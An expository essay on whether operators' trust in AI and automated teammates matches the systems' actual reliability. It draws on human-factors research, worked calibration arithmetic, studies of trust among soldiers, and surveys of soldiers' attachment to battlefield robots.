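# Whether operator trust in AI teammates tracks their actual reliability

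## What it means for trust to match reliability

People who work with automated systems have to decide how far to rely on them. A pilot can let the autopilot land the plane or land it by hand. An intelligence analyst can accept an image classifier's detection of a vehicle or check the image again. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have examined such choices for decades, mostly in cockpits, ships and process plants. Armed forces now face these choices with systems they would like to treat as teammates. The operator is the person who supervises, directs or works beside such a system and can accept, check or override what it does. "AI teammate" here means any system with its own part of a shared task.

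An operator's trust may follow the system's record, but soldiers appear to judge one another by shared risk, familiarity and reputation, and they could judge machines the same way. Trust could then be too low or too high, and *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of the US military's plans for human-machine teams, describes both possibilities. Operators who trust too little leave capable systems idle and lose time, while those who trust too much rely on limited or untested technology where a mistake can kill.

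Real cases support each worry. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review whose vocabulary most later work uses, cites the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for a day or more, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

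The same person may distrust AI in general but trust a particular machine too much. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), two serving US officers and a defence researcher, observe in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* that operators list many reasons for not trusting AI, while people who use new technology often trust it more than they should. They cite a survey in which 82% of Americans were at least as wary of AI as excited by it, along with cases of drivers who fell asleep with Tesla's Autopilot engaged. Their behavioural evidence comes mainly from motorists and consumers, so it is a weak guide to how trained crews behave, but it does show that people's use of a particular machine can contradict their opinion of AI in general.

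### Trust, reliance and reliability

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an output unchecked or leaving the system to act. They connect the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent reliance from following trust. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because three other tasks need attention.

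Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads operators to miss failures or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for how it affects the people who must work with the result. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

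False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. For example, an alarm might detect 99% of real faults and also sound in 1% of checks where there is no fault. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, the alarm will sound about eleven times in a thousand checks, and about ten of those will be false. The system classifies 99% of cases correctly, but only 9% of its alarms are right, so an operator who starts to ignore them has correctly noticed that most are false.

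Reliability needs to be defined narrowly, as how often a system does a given kind of task correctly under given conditions. Konaev and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulation but coped badly with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as jaywalkers. No single percentage could describe that car's reliability, and one is even harder to give for language model agents because people use them for many different kinds of work.

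Calibration is the match between trust and reliability. Trust above what the reliability warrants is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust.

### Right on average, or right task by task

Trust can match reliability on average or task by task, and the difference can be large. Suppose an AI agent handles 80 routine tasks and 20 hard ones, and gets 95% of the routine tasks and 50% of the hard ones right. It makes 4 errors on the routine tasks and 10 on the hard ones, so it is right 86% of the time overall.

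An operator who expects the agent to be right 86% of the time on every task has the correct average, but that figure is 9 points too low for the routine tasks and 36 points too high for the hard ones. If the operator accepts everything because of it, 14 errors per 100 tasks go through. An operator who knows which tasks are hard and catches every error among them lets 4 through.

| What the operator does | Tasks checked | Errors let through |
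|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 14 |
| Checks 20 tasks at random | 20 | about 11 |
| Checks the 20 hard tasks | 20 | 4 |
| Checks everything | 100 | 0 |

Checking at random takes as much effort as checking the hard tasks but catches fewer than 3 errors on average, so the gain comes from knowing which tasks to check. Undertrust also increases errors. An operator who does all 100 tasks alone with 80% accuracy makes 20 errors, more than would have gotten through if the operator had accepted all of the agent's answers.

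Lee and See have terms for these finer matches. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in automation's capability. Functional specificity means trusting each function or mode according to its own capability, and temporal specificity means adjusting trust as conditions change. Some evidence suggests that people can trust functions separately. In process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones.

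Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, consider the extreme case of a classifier that is right only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows the user which cases it tends to get right, the user can reasonably trust it on those. On their account, trusting a model's correctness means understanding the pattern that separates its successes from its failures, which a high overall score does not reveal.

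### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

*calibration error = T − R*

T is the percentage of tasks that the operator expects the system to get right, and R is the percentage that it does get right. T − R is positive when the operator overtrusts the system and negative when the operator undertrusts it. For the operator who expects 86% on every kind of task, the overall error is zero, even though the operator undertrusts the system by 9 percentage points on 80% of the work and overtrusts it by 36 points on the other 20%. Averaging the sizes of these gaps, weighted by share of the work, keeps them from canceling out: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 36 = 14.4 percentage points.

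The formula requires a forecast from the operator, and most trust questionnaires don't collect one. An operator who gives a score of five on a seven-point scale isn't predicting that the system will be right 71% of the time. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, say the field has no standard measure and propose one that doesn't require a questionnaire. They add up the reward a team would have earned by following the best opinion at every decision, then subtract what it actually earned. With one point for each correct result, the operator who accepts everything in the example loses 14 points, and the one who catches the errors on the hard tasks loses 4. A drawback is that the method treats reliance as a stand-in for trust, so an operator who doubts an output but accepts it for lack of time to check scores as badly as one who believes it.

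Reliance is also hard to infer from behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. The older approach counts following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. But someone who would have reached the same answer alone has not relied on the advice. Newer studies therefore ask participants for a decision both before and after they see the advice. Relative AI reliance describes people who switch from a wrong initial answer to correct advice, and relative self-reliance describes people who keep a correct initial answer despite wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices, often for tasks in which they had no stake.

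Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely appropriately, and other evidence supports this. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) gathered the published correlations between trust and dependence, their word for reliance, and found that they were quite low on average. People who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence when reliability increased.

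One small study found the same pattern in military aviators. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 active-duty aviators complete four sessions of a flight simulation that involved several tasks at once. Each task had optional automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators' general readiness to trust technology predicted how much they trusted this system, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it. They used automation more often for resource management and tracking, the more dynamic tasks, and were more likely to follow prompts to turn it on when their workload was high. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use, but probably not a strong one.

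Operators' stated trust in a machine can differ from how they use it, partly because of self-confidence. Lee and See report that operators tend to keep manual control when they trust themselves more than the machine, so two people with equal trust in a system can treat it differently. The effort of setting up the automation and the wording of the trust question also contribute to the gap. Konaev and colleagues cite a global survey in which 70% of Chinese respondents and 25% of Americans said they trusted AI, but also earlier research on attitudes towards robots in which the Americans were the most positive. Such general questions may measure culture or mood more than any judgement of a machine.

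Trust is still related to reliance, and the low correlations come from comparing different people. In work by Lee and Moray that Lee and See review, a model of the same operators over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in their reliance. A person's reliance may well rise and fall with their own trust, even if the most trusting person in a group is not the heaviest user.

### How little a clean record proves

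Experience can correct an operator's miscalibrated trust when failures are common, but it does so very slowly when they are rare. Suppose an operator watches a system complete 50 tasks without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. At 95% confidence, then, the operator can rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

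A system that fails once in a hundred tasks has a 61% chance of completing 50 tasks without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 tasks without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. At ten tasks a day, an operator would need about 30 days for the first and 300 for the second.

Even this is generous, because it assumes that the tasks are alike and that the operator notices every failure. If one task in two hundred is hard, the operator has a 78% chance of seeing no hard tasks in the first fifty, and the clean record then holds no information about how the system handles them. Operators also watch trusted automation less, as Lee and See point out, so they may miss its occasional faults and go on trusting it. Distrusted automation stays switched off and builds no record. This is worst for systems that act, such as a pump controller,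 because operators can judge them only while they are running. If a system only highlights possible targets, operators can watch it without depending on it.

In experiments, people who had several jobs and very reliable automation missed many of its failures, while people whose only job was to watch it caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots did no better than the novices. In a related flight simulation, ten minutes of manual control in the middle of the session helped people detect substantially more of the later failures.

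People's trust depends on more than the number of failures they see. Lee and See found that early unreliability depresses trust even after a system improves, and that a machine's worst behaviour affects trust more than its ordinary performance. A small fault with unpredictable effects damages trust more than a large but constant one. This is sensible because an operator can work around a constant error, so trust that departs from the failure count is not always mistaken.

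When operators have little evidence of a system's reliability, they may base their trust on other things. Those who have read a description of what the system is for may start with faith in its purpose, before they have seen it perform. They may also rely on what others tell them. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research needs for military teams, suggests that such social influences on trust may become more prominent as AI systems gain autonomy.

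Hearsay can improve or worsen calibration. Twenty operators who each report 50 tasks without a failure have 1,000 between them, enough to rule out failure rates above 0.3%, which none of them could do alone. The value of pooling depends on whether the reports are honest and the tasks similar. Other social cues may transfer less well from people to machines. Lee and See warn that automation has no intentions of its own and, unlike a human teammate, does not know whether anyone trusts it.

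### Right for the wrong reason

An operator can have the right level of trust by luck. Jacovi and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, under which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They imagine a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. A well-funded project tends to have both a good interface and a good model, so this user will often be right. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, the user's trust would not change. Suppose the interface had led the operator in the earlier example to expect 86% accuracy, and a software update then cut the agent's reliability to 60%. The calibration error would rise from zero to 26 points, and nothing on the screen would prompt the operator to correct it.

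Following from their definition, Jacovi and colleagues' test is to measure trust, change the system's actual quality, and measure trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Trust based on reputation can pass this test, because they accept a long record of success or an expert's assessment as a legitimate route from trustworthiness to trust. By this test, the reliability experiments that Patton and Wickens reviewed are mildly encouraging, since people's ratings responded when the automation improved. The test is hard to run outside a laboratory because commanders won't secretly degrade a weapon system to see whether its crew's trust changes, so field researchers have to rely on upgrades, accidents and comparisons between systems.

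Some researchers doubt that calibration deserves this much attention. The National Academies committee, drawing on work by Chiou and Lee, notes that well-calibrated trust has not reliably produced better performance. If the operator and the machine fail on the same tasks, knowing that the machine is weak there does not help. The operator who let only 4 errors through had to know which tasks were hard and be good at them. The committee adds that it can be right to rely on a system that does a task worse than the operator would, if this frees the operator for something more important. An observer who scored only that task would call this reliance misuse.

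Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied trust calibration to problems it doesn't suit. Calibration presupposes that someone knows the right answer, the benchmark doesn't change and the options are settled in advance. They describe a hiker in fog who asks an AI tool which path is shorter. The tool answers correctly, and the hiker takes the path, finds no shelter from a storm, slips and is hurt. The hiker's trust matched the tool's reliability, but the harder decision of whether to press on at all never came up. Benk and Sokol do not call trust irrelevant, and they accept calibration for well-defined problems.

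Many of an operator's decisions have a correct answer, such as whether the vehicle in an image is a tank, and someone can often check it later. A commander's decision about whether the unit should attack that afternoon may not have a correct answer, and the image classifier's calibration score doesn't measure how well the commander chose.

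## How soldiers come to trust one another

Most of what researchers know about trust among soldiers comes from questionnaires and interviews, a few of them conducted within weeks of combat. In 2003 Patrick Sweeney, a US Army colonel, broke off a doctorate in social psychology to join the invasion of Iraq and took surveys with him. According to Wake Forest University's *Patrick Sweeney research featured in ‘The 3 C’s of Trust’*, he gave them to officers, non-commissioned officers and enlisted soldiers during the fight for Baghdad. The soldiers trusted leaders they saw as competent, caring and of good character, and competence mattered most.

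In *The Importance of Moral Courage*, Sweeney ranks ten attributes of leaders whom soldiers can trust in combat. Competence comes first, followed by loyalty, honesty, leading by example and self-control. A personal connection with subordinates comes ninth. He dates the research to May 2003, when the main fighting was over, so some soldiers may have answered from recent memory.

Sweeney, Thompson and Blanton (2009), in *Trust and Influence in Combat*, tested a model of how soldiers come to trust their leaders, using one study in combat and one outside it. The model starts from interdependence, meaning that what happens to each person depends on what others do. Leaders earn trust by making this interdependence cooperative, so that they and their soldiers gain or lose together, and by being credible, which takes competence and good character. The organisation helps if its structures encourage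 leaders to cooperate with their groups. Soldiers accept more influence from leaders they trust more.

In this model, shared risk is part of cooperative interdependence. Thompson, Adams and Niven (2014) explain in *The Human Dimensions of Operations*, a Canadian military handbook, that leaders build this relationship by sharing hardships, risks, information and resources, and by stressing common interests. A leader who shares the danger may therefore gain trust without showing any more skill.

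Sweeney and his co-authors used structural equation modelling, which checks whether a proposed network of causes could have produced the correlations in the data. A modified version of their model fit the data in both studies. Other networks might fit too, since soldiers who already follow a leader willingly may come to think the leader competent. The studies also measured leaders' competence as their subordinates saw it.

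### Four judgements that move together

Researchers working for the Canadian military tried to separate the judgements that make up trust. Interviews with armoured reconnaissance crews suggested four. Adams, Waldherr and Sartori (2008) define them in *Trust in Teams Scale Trust in Leaders Scale*, a manual for the resulting questionnaires. Competence is having the skills to be effective in some domain. Integrity means a person is honourable and their words match their actions. Benevolence is genuine care and concern for others, and predictability is consistent behaviour.

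The team questionnaire has five statements for each dimension, and soldiers rate their agreement from one to seven. "My teammates know what they are doing" measures competence, for example, and "My teammates watch my back" measures benevolence. None of the statements contains the word "trust", partly because people might exaggerate their trust if asked directly and partly because some soldiers disliked thinking about it in "touchy-feely" terms.

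Thompson and colleagues point out that not everyone in a team of specialists can be a sniper, but a competent teammate can support the sniper and knows the limits of their own skills. One soldier they quote thought that competence, predictability and concern for the troops mattered most in combat. If soldiers weigh the dimensions of trust according to the task, their trust could be quite precise.

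*Validating the Trust in Teams and Trust in Leaders Scales* (Adams and Sartori, 2006) tested the questionnaires on soldiers from a Canadian battalion and analysed the answers of the 220 who worked in a team. Average scores ranged from 4.96 for benevolence to 5.40 for competence. Soldiers who rated their teammates highly on one dimension usually rated them highly on the others. Correlations between the four scores were between 0.75 and 0.83, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

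The soldiers also completed a trust questionnaire that Zolin and Hinds had developed with teams of engineering students. It has scores for care, integrity and ability, which should correspond to benevolence, integrity and competence. If soldiers were judging these qualities separately, each Canadian score should have correlated most strongly with its counterpart.

| Canadian score | Care | Integrity | Ability |
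|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Integrity | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Competence | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Benevolence and integrity both correlated more strongly with the ability score than with their counterparts. The ability score correlated slightly more strongly with benevolence than with competence. Correlations with a Dutch military questionnaire were equally flat, with the Canadian competence score correlating at 0.52 or 0.53 with each of the four Dutch scores.

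One explanation is that soldiers form a general impression of their teammates and answer most of the questions from it. Adams and Sartori suspect the problem may lie in the other questionnaires, because nobody had established that their scores measured separate things. When they tested their own questionnaire, a model with four related factors fitted the answers clearly better than a model with one. Confidence in the platoon's combat abilities was also more closely related to the competence score than to the other three. Soldiers can apparently tell the four qualities apart, even though their ratings of them rise and fall together.

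The overlap might also be accurate. A conscientious soldier may practise more, keep more promises and take better care of others. If so, a good general impression would be a reasonable guide to skill. Testing this would require a measure of skill that does not come from the raters.

### Trusting people they hardly know

The Canadian questionnaires mainly measure person-based trust, which develops through direct experience of someone. Category-based trust comes before any such experience and is based on a person's rank, role, reputation or group. Soldiers often need category-based trust because their teams keep changing. In the validation study, only 9% of soldiers reported no changes in their team over the previous year, and 29% reported more than seven. Thompson and colleagues quote one soldier's complaint about leaders: "by the time you start to trust someone they're gone".

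Canadian soldiers had fairly high trust in new teammates from the start. They also expected better results, such as fewer casualties, when they believed their teammates came from their own regiment. This could be sensible if regiments train to a common standard, because membership would then be some evidence of a person's ability. But reservists who joined regular units felt they had to work twice as hard to prove themselves, whatever their individual ability.

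People can base trust on an arbitrary category, as in a civilian experiment that Adams and Sartori review. Spector and Jones asked 127 professionals in US offices how far they would trust a hypothetical new member of their project team. Neither the newcomer's rank nor whether they came from inside the organisation made a significant difference. But men trusted a new male colleague more than a new female one, although the scenarios gave no evidence that he was more reliable.

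Experience can gradually replace these assumptions. Shamir and Lapidot followed Israeli officer cadets, who trained in teams of 15 to 20 under an assigned leader. Three days into the course, cadets' trust in their leader depended partly on how trusting they were in general and on their trust in the system that had appointed the leader. Two-thirds of the way through, both links were weaker. Team membership explained between 1% and 13% of the variation in trust at the start, depending on the measure, and between 10% and 55% later. Shamir and Lapidot believe teammates reached a shared view by talking. Adams and Sartori object that nobody recorded such conversations, and cadets in a team could also have agreed because they had all watched the same leader.

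Some units have to fight before their members have served together. *Cohesion during military operations* (Ben-Shalom, Lehrer and Ben-Ari, 2005) draws on observations of Israeli combat units during the Al-Aqsa Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Commanders often assembled "instant units" for an operation from parts of different organisations whose members had no common background. The researchers report that the units' fighting power did not suffer. They attribute this partly to swift trust, which members of a new team extend at once, before they have any shared history.

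This is good evidence that soldiers can fight well without knowing each other well. It is weaker evidence that swift trust was the reason they fought well, because common training and clear roles could have produced both the trust and the performance. If so, the strangers were reliable because of training and roles that their new comrades could reasonably assume they had. Swift trust would be riskier in an army whose standards varied from unit to unit.

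### Friendship or commitment to the task

Many military writers have thought that soldiers need stronger ties than these. Wong, Kolditz and colleagues (2003), in *Why They Fight*, trace the idea through studies of the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, in which soldiers seemed to fight mainly for one another. They also interviewed more than 40 US soldiers and marines in Iraq, over 30 Iraqi prisoners of war and more than a dozen reporters who had travelled with US units. They asked the troops what had mattered most in keeping them going, a question Samuel Stouffer had put to American soldiers in the 1940s. The Americans most often answered that they were fighting for their "buddies".

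Wong and colleagues conclude that these ties make soldiers feel responsible for their comrades, and also safer, because they believe someone is looking out for them. One driver described keeping his eyes on the road because he trusted a friend called Taylor to watch everything else. He relied on Taylor enough to stop checking what was behind him. Wong and colleagues stress that such trust includes a belief that a comrade cares what happens to you, as well as confidence in the comrade's skill or training.

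The reporters' accounts are useful because the reporters were outsiders. Most formed close bonds with the soldiers, which made them feel safer and let them concentrate on their work. One thought that facing snipers and an artillery attack with a young lieutenant had helped the two of them bond. Few reporters are well placed to assess an infantry unit's competence, so some of their sense of safety probably came more from shared danger and companionship than from judging the soldiers' skill.

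The Iraqi prisoners, mostly low-ranking conscripts, said they had fought because they feared punishment by the Baath Party. They described units split by tribe and region, in which soldiers had little loyalty to one another and many surrendered. Wong and colleagues treat the Iraqi army as an example of what happens without social cohesion and leadership. But these units also had problems that closer friendships would not have solved. They were badly trained and far below strength, and one officer had no map, no plan and no contact with headquarters.

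Robert MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin disputed the study's conclusions in 2006. They distinguish social cohesion, the emotional bonds among members of a group, from task cohesion, their shared commitment to a goal. According to the Palm Center's press release about the dispute, *Scholars Debate Combat Motivation Of U.S. Soldiers* (2006), they argue that research has linked task cohesion to performance but has found no reliable link for social cohesion, and that too much social cohesion can produce cliques and resentment. They add that interviews like those in Iraq cannot show that friendship caused the US Army's success.

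Wong replied that the critics had attacked a claim he had not made. He had studied why soldiers keep fighting despite the danger, not how well they fight. He and his co-authors also thought separating the two kinds of cohesion was best left to "the antiseptic experiments of academia".

Both sides had a stake in the answer. The US military was using unit cohesion to justify its ban on openly gay service members, and the Army was planning to keep soldiers together in the same brigade for three years because it expected shared experience to make them fight better. Belkin directed the centre that issued the press release.

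Wong's reply is fair about motivation, but his critics' point matters more for whether trust matches reliability. If friendship makes soldiers readier to rely on one another without making them perform better, close friends could easily trust each other too much. The interviews can't rule this out because they include no measure of performance. Competence may also lead to friendship, since people may grow fond of comrades who keep them alive.

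The Canadian data point weakly in that direction. When Adams and Sartori used all four trust scores to predict whether soldiers saw "togetherness" in their platoon, competence was the only significant predictor, and benevolence added almost nothing. However, the scores overlap so much that it is hard to separate their effects. The wider research has not settled the matter either. Grossman, Nolan and colleagues (2022), in *The team cohesion-performance relationship*, call cohesion an important precursor of team performance but complain that researchers have defined and measured it inconsistently. *The Call to Arms* (2026), a study of Israeli reservists, describes research on motivation as still lacking a theoretical grounding.

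### Whether soldiers' trust is accurate

Nearly all of this research measures soldiers' perceptions. To learn whether their trust follows reliability, researchers would need to compare, for example, teammates' trust in a driver with the driver's record of accidents and breakdowns. Researchers can collect such data. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues used both trust measures and gunnery scores for crews who worked with armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020.

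The Canadian validation study had no such record. Soldiers who trusted their teams more were more likely to say that their platoon was ready for combat, and the four trust scores together explained 17% of the variation in their answers. Adams and Sartori acknowledge that these answers were expectations and that high-trust teams might not do better on operations. Of the soldiers who reported whether they had been on an operation with their current team, 89% had not. Most had been on field exercises together, so their trust had some basis.

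Soldiers seem to notice when old evidence about a leader may no longer apply. Thompson and colleagues describe a later study by Sweeney in which about half of the US soldiers surveyed after a deployment had reconsidered their trust in their leaders before going into combat. They recalled how those leaders had behaved in training, rehearsals and checks before missions. In 35% of these cases, the soldiers came to see their leader as less competent. Trust tended to be lower in leaders who lacked combat experience or had trouble handling stress, both plausible signs of how a leader will perform under fire. Other leaders kept the trust they had earned in training or gained more.

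In a Dutch study, Van der Kloet measured trust in six teams before a deployment, about halfway through and two weeks after their return, and found that the average barely changed. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the previous point, because the respondents differed from one survey to the next, as Adams and Sartori point out, and a flat average can hide rising trust in some comrades and falling trust in others.

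People also react differently to different kinds of failure, and this can be reasonable. Thompson and colleagues report that failures of competence usually do less lasting damage than failures of integrity, where a single dishonest act may ruin someone's standing. Suppose that competent soldiers botch a certain repair 5% of the time and incompetent ones 20%. One botched repair multiplies the odds that a soldier is incompetent by 4. Suppose also that honest soldiers falsely claim to have done a safety check 1% of the time, and dishonest ones 20%. One false claim multiplies the odds that a soldier is dishonest by 20.

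Trust can stay low for longer than the evidence justifies. In experiments with Canadian reservists, trust never fully recovered after a violation, and it was especially hard to rebuild after failures of benevolence or integrity. The reservists placed more trust in members of their own regiment, but this did not protect those members after a violation.

### What the cues are worth when the partner is a machine

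By the same arithmetic, shared risk, familiarity or reputation is evidence of a partner's reliability only if reliable partners are more likely to display it than unreliable ones. A cue that meets this condition for a comrade may not meet it for a machine.

Shared risk is a good reason to trust people because comrades can be harmed by their own mistakes. For example, a mechanic who has just repaired a vehicle might agree to ride in it through dangerous country. If 80% of careful mechanics would agree but only 40% of careless ones would, learning that this mechanic agreed doubles the odds that he or she is careful, raising a 50% chance to 67%. Thompson and colleagues note that soldiers often have no such choice because the army assigns them to units and tasks. Obeying an order to ride along is no evidence that a mechanic is careful, but a mechanic who knows about the order before starting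 the repair has a strong reason to do it carefully.

Shared risk is mostly evidence of effort. It can't give an untrained mechanic the skill to find a fault, and fear may make a mechanic's work worse. Soldiers who trust a leader for sharing their hardships still need other evidence of the leader's skills, such as map reading.

This cue is almost useless for judging a machine. A ground robot will drive into a minefield whether its navigation software is good or bad, so seeing it do so doesn't change the odds that the software is good. Developers could train the software to avoid damage to the robot, which might make it drive more carefully. But an operator would learn this from tests, and the robot's presence in the minefield would add no information. Software that protects the robot could also put the soldiers beside it in more danger.

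The people who build or operate a machine can still have something at stake. An engineer who rides in an autonomous vehicle has a reason to get the braking software right, and so does a company that would lose its contract after a crash. A remote pilot is a harder case, because the pilot is skilled and makes decisions but will not die if the aircraft crashes. Ground troops who prefer a pilot in the cockpit might value the pilot's exposure to danger or simply the view from the aircraft.

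Familiarity helps soldiers predict what a teammate will do if the teammate's behaviour stays much the same. People's temperament and habits usually last, though someone who was steady in training may panic under fire. Personal knowledge may also help, since seeing how a friend handles bad news at home may give a soldier some idea of how that friend will handle an ambush. The Canadian soldiers said they knew about 59% of their teammates well at work and 36% well as people.

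An operator can sometimes learn more from experience with a machine than from similar experience with a fellow soldier. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and copies running the same version on the same hardware should behave alike under the same conditions, so an operator can learn about one robot by using another. But an update can change a machine's behaviour overnight, and an operator may need a month of failure-free work to rule out even a modest failure rate. If the supplier issues a major update every month, the operator's evidence may be out of date by the time there is enough of it.

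Knowing a friend as a person has no obvious equivalent with a machine. Operators who spend months with a bomb-disposal robot can learn useful things about it, such as that it pulls to the left on gravel. They may also grow attached to it, but their attachment is no evidence of how well it will handle the next slope.

Reputation is informative if its sources are independent. Twenty soldiers who have each served under an officer know far more than one soldier, but twenty who have heard the same story in the canteen do not. If each report is equally accurate and the errors in any two have a correlation of *r*, then the average of *n* reports is as precise as this many independent ones:

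*n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Twenty reports with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.9 independent reports. The agreement among the Israeli cadets is therefore hard to interpret. It might have come from separate observations of the same leader, or from one persuasive cadet.

Moreland and Levine, whose work Adams and Sartori review, argue that when a newcomer lets a group down, members who had doubts may also lose trust in those who vouched for the newcomer. A soldier who could lose standing this way has a reason to be careful about whom they recommend.

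A machine's reputation can rest on far more experience than any soldier's if many units run the same version on similar tasks and record the failures. But it can also rest on very little evidence, as when a sales demonstration, a commander's briefing and a news article all repeat the results of one trial on a dry test range. Category-based trust has the same weakness, because "AI" is a much looser category than a regiment with a common training standard, and one system's success is little evidence that another, built differently for a different job, will succeed.

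Soldiers may form general impressions of their comrades, and doing the same with machines is another hazard. In a person, kindness and honesty might go along with conscientious work. But a developer can make a machine friendlier without making it more accurate, so an operator who infers competence from warmth could be badly wrong.

Soldiers know that a drone isn't afraid to die, and those who can tell a brave comrade from a competent one may have no trouble ignoring apparent courage when they judge a machine. Some evidence supports this. In experiments by Dunn and Schweitzer that Adams and Sartori describe, people who had just written about something that made them angry trusted an unfamiliar co-worker less, even though the co-worker had nothing to do with it. People who were aware of their anger did not show this effect. Operators who notice an irrelevant cue may be able to discount it in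 the same way.

People do not always know what influences their trust. When Canadian researchers asked soldiers what mattered in deciding whom to trust, the soldiers rated rank, reputation and awards least important. Yet soldiers in the same research programme expected fewer casualties alongside members of their own regiment, which, like rank, is a category a person belongs to. An operator could similarly deny, sincerely, caring whether a machine is exposed to the same danger and still rely on it more when it is. Interviews will not settle whether this happens, but experiments could if they varied the risk to the machine and kept its reliability the same.

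## Soldiers and their ground robots

In January 2005 a US Navy bomb-disposal technician brought the remains of a robot in a box to the robot repair shop at Camp Victory, near Baghdad. He had named the robot Scooby-Doo, and a roadside bomb had blown it to pieces. Ted Bogosh, the marine who ran the shop, told him it was beyond repair and offered him a new one. The technician was visibly upset and wanted Scooby-Doo back instead.

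*Soldier and Robot Interaction in Combat Environments* (Kolb, 2012) opens with this version of the story, which Bogosh had told to the press. *Soldiers bond with battlefield robots* (Rothstein, 2006) reports an earlier version from Colin Angle, chief executive of iRobot, which made the robot. According to Angle, Scooby-Doo had completed 35 successful missions, and a soldier begged the repair technicians to fix it "because he saved my life". Neither Bogosh nor Angle had operated the robot, and Angle had a commercial interest in praising it.

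Kolb surveyed robot users and found that only a minority had named their robots and very few had given them ranks or medals. Other writers made such behaviour sound normal. In *The Hurt Blocker*, Macmillan (2010) writes that most of these robots have names and that many go home draped in American flags. Gizmodo also describes promotions, Purple Hearts and funerals.

The story is good evidence that one technician cared about one robot, but weak evidence of how far he trusted it. He had a record of its performance, because someone had painted the robot's missions on its head. If those 35 missions were the only ones, they would rule out a failure rate above about 8% with 95% confidence. But a list of successes leaves out the times a robot lost its radio link or got stuck. A new robot of the same model would probably have worked about as well, so he may have been grieving, or he may have wanted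 to keep a machine whose handling he knew.

### A survey and a set of interviews

Kolb, a career Army officer, expected soldiers to bond with their robots, and expected the bond to be stronger with ground robots than with aircraft and stronger in combat. In September 2011 he put a questionnaire online and recruited people through the Army's web portal and his own contacts. About 540 participants had worked with a robot, and 155 had not. Of the robot users, 62% mostly used unmanned aircraft, 30% mostly ground robots and 8% both equally.

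He looked for signs that people saw their robots as something like comrades. About a third (34%) had named their robot, 6% had given it a rank and 7% a medal or badge. Only 38 of the 172 names they supplied were ordinary human names, and 26 were "Johnny 5", after a film robot that looks like one of iRobot's models. Naming a robot may not mean much, since 58% of the whole sample had named a car, truck, boat or weapon. When asked how soldiers should treat a robot, 64% of users chose "a piece of equipment" and 30% "a member of the team".

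Kolb also asked users how they would feel if their robot were destroyed in combat. Forty per cent would not be sorry at all, and 11% would be very or extremely sad. By comparison, 81% of all respondents would be very sad or devastated if their favourite teammate were wounded, and 41% if their least favourite were. Kolb concludes that soldiers showed little or no tendency to bond with robots, but he defines bonding strictly, as a close relationship that goes beyond liking. A looser definition could count the 60% of users who would be at least slightly sad to lose their robot.

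Most users (69%) would rather have a damaged robot repaired than replaced, as Scooby-Doo's operator did. Several said they would choose whichever was cheaper for the Army, and one wanted whichever was faster, so a preference for repair is poor evidence of grief.

| Answer | Aircraft users | Ground robot users |
|---|---|---|
| Had named the robot | 26% | 42% |
| Had given it a rank | 4% | 9% |
| Had given it a medal or badge | 5% | 9% |
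| Would not be sorry at all if it were destroyed | 39% | 42% |
| Would prefer repair to replacement | 72% | 63% |
| Rated it "not at all intelligent" | 28% | 52% |
| Thought robots would definitely save many lives | 77% | 60% |

Ground robot users were more likely to name their robots and give them ranks. Kolb had predicted this because these users work closer to their machines. The difference in giving robots medals was not statistically significant, and ground robot users were no sadder at the thought of losing a robot.

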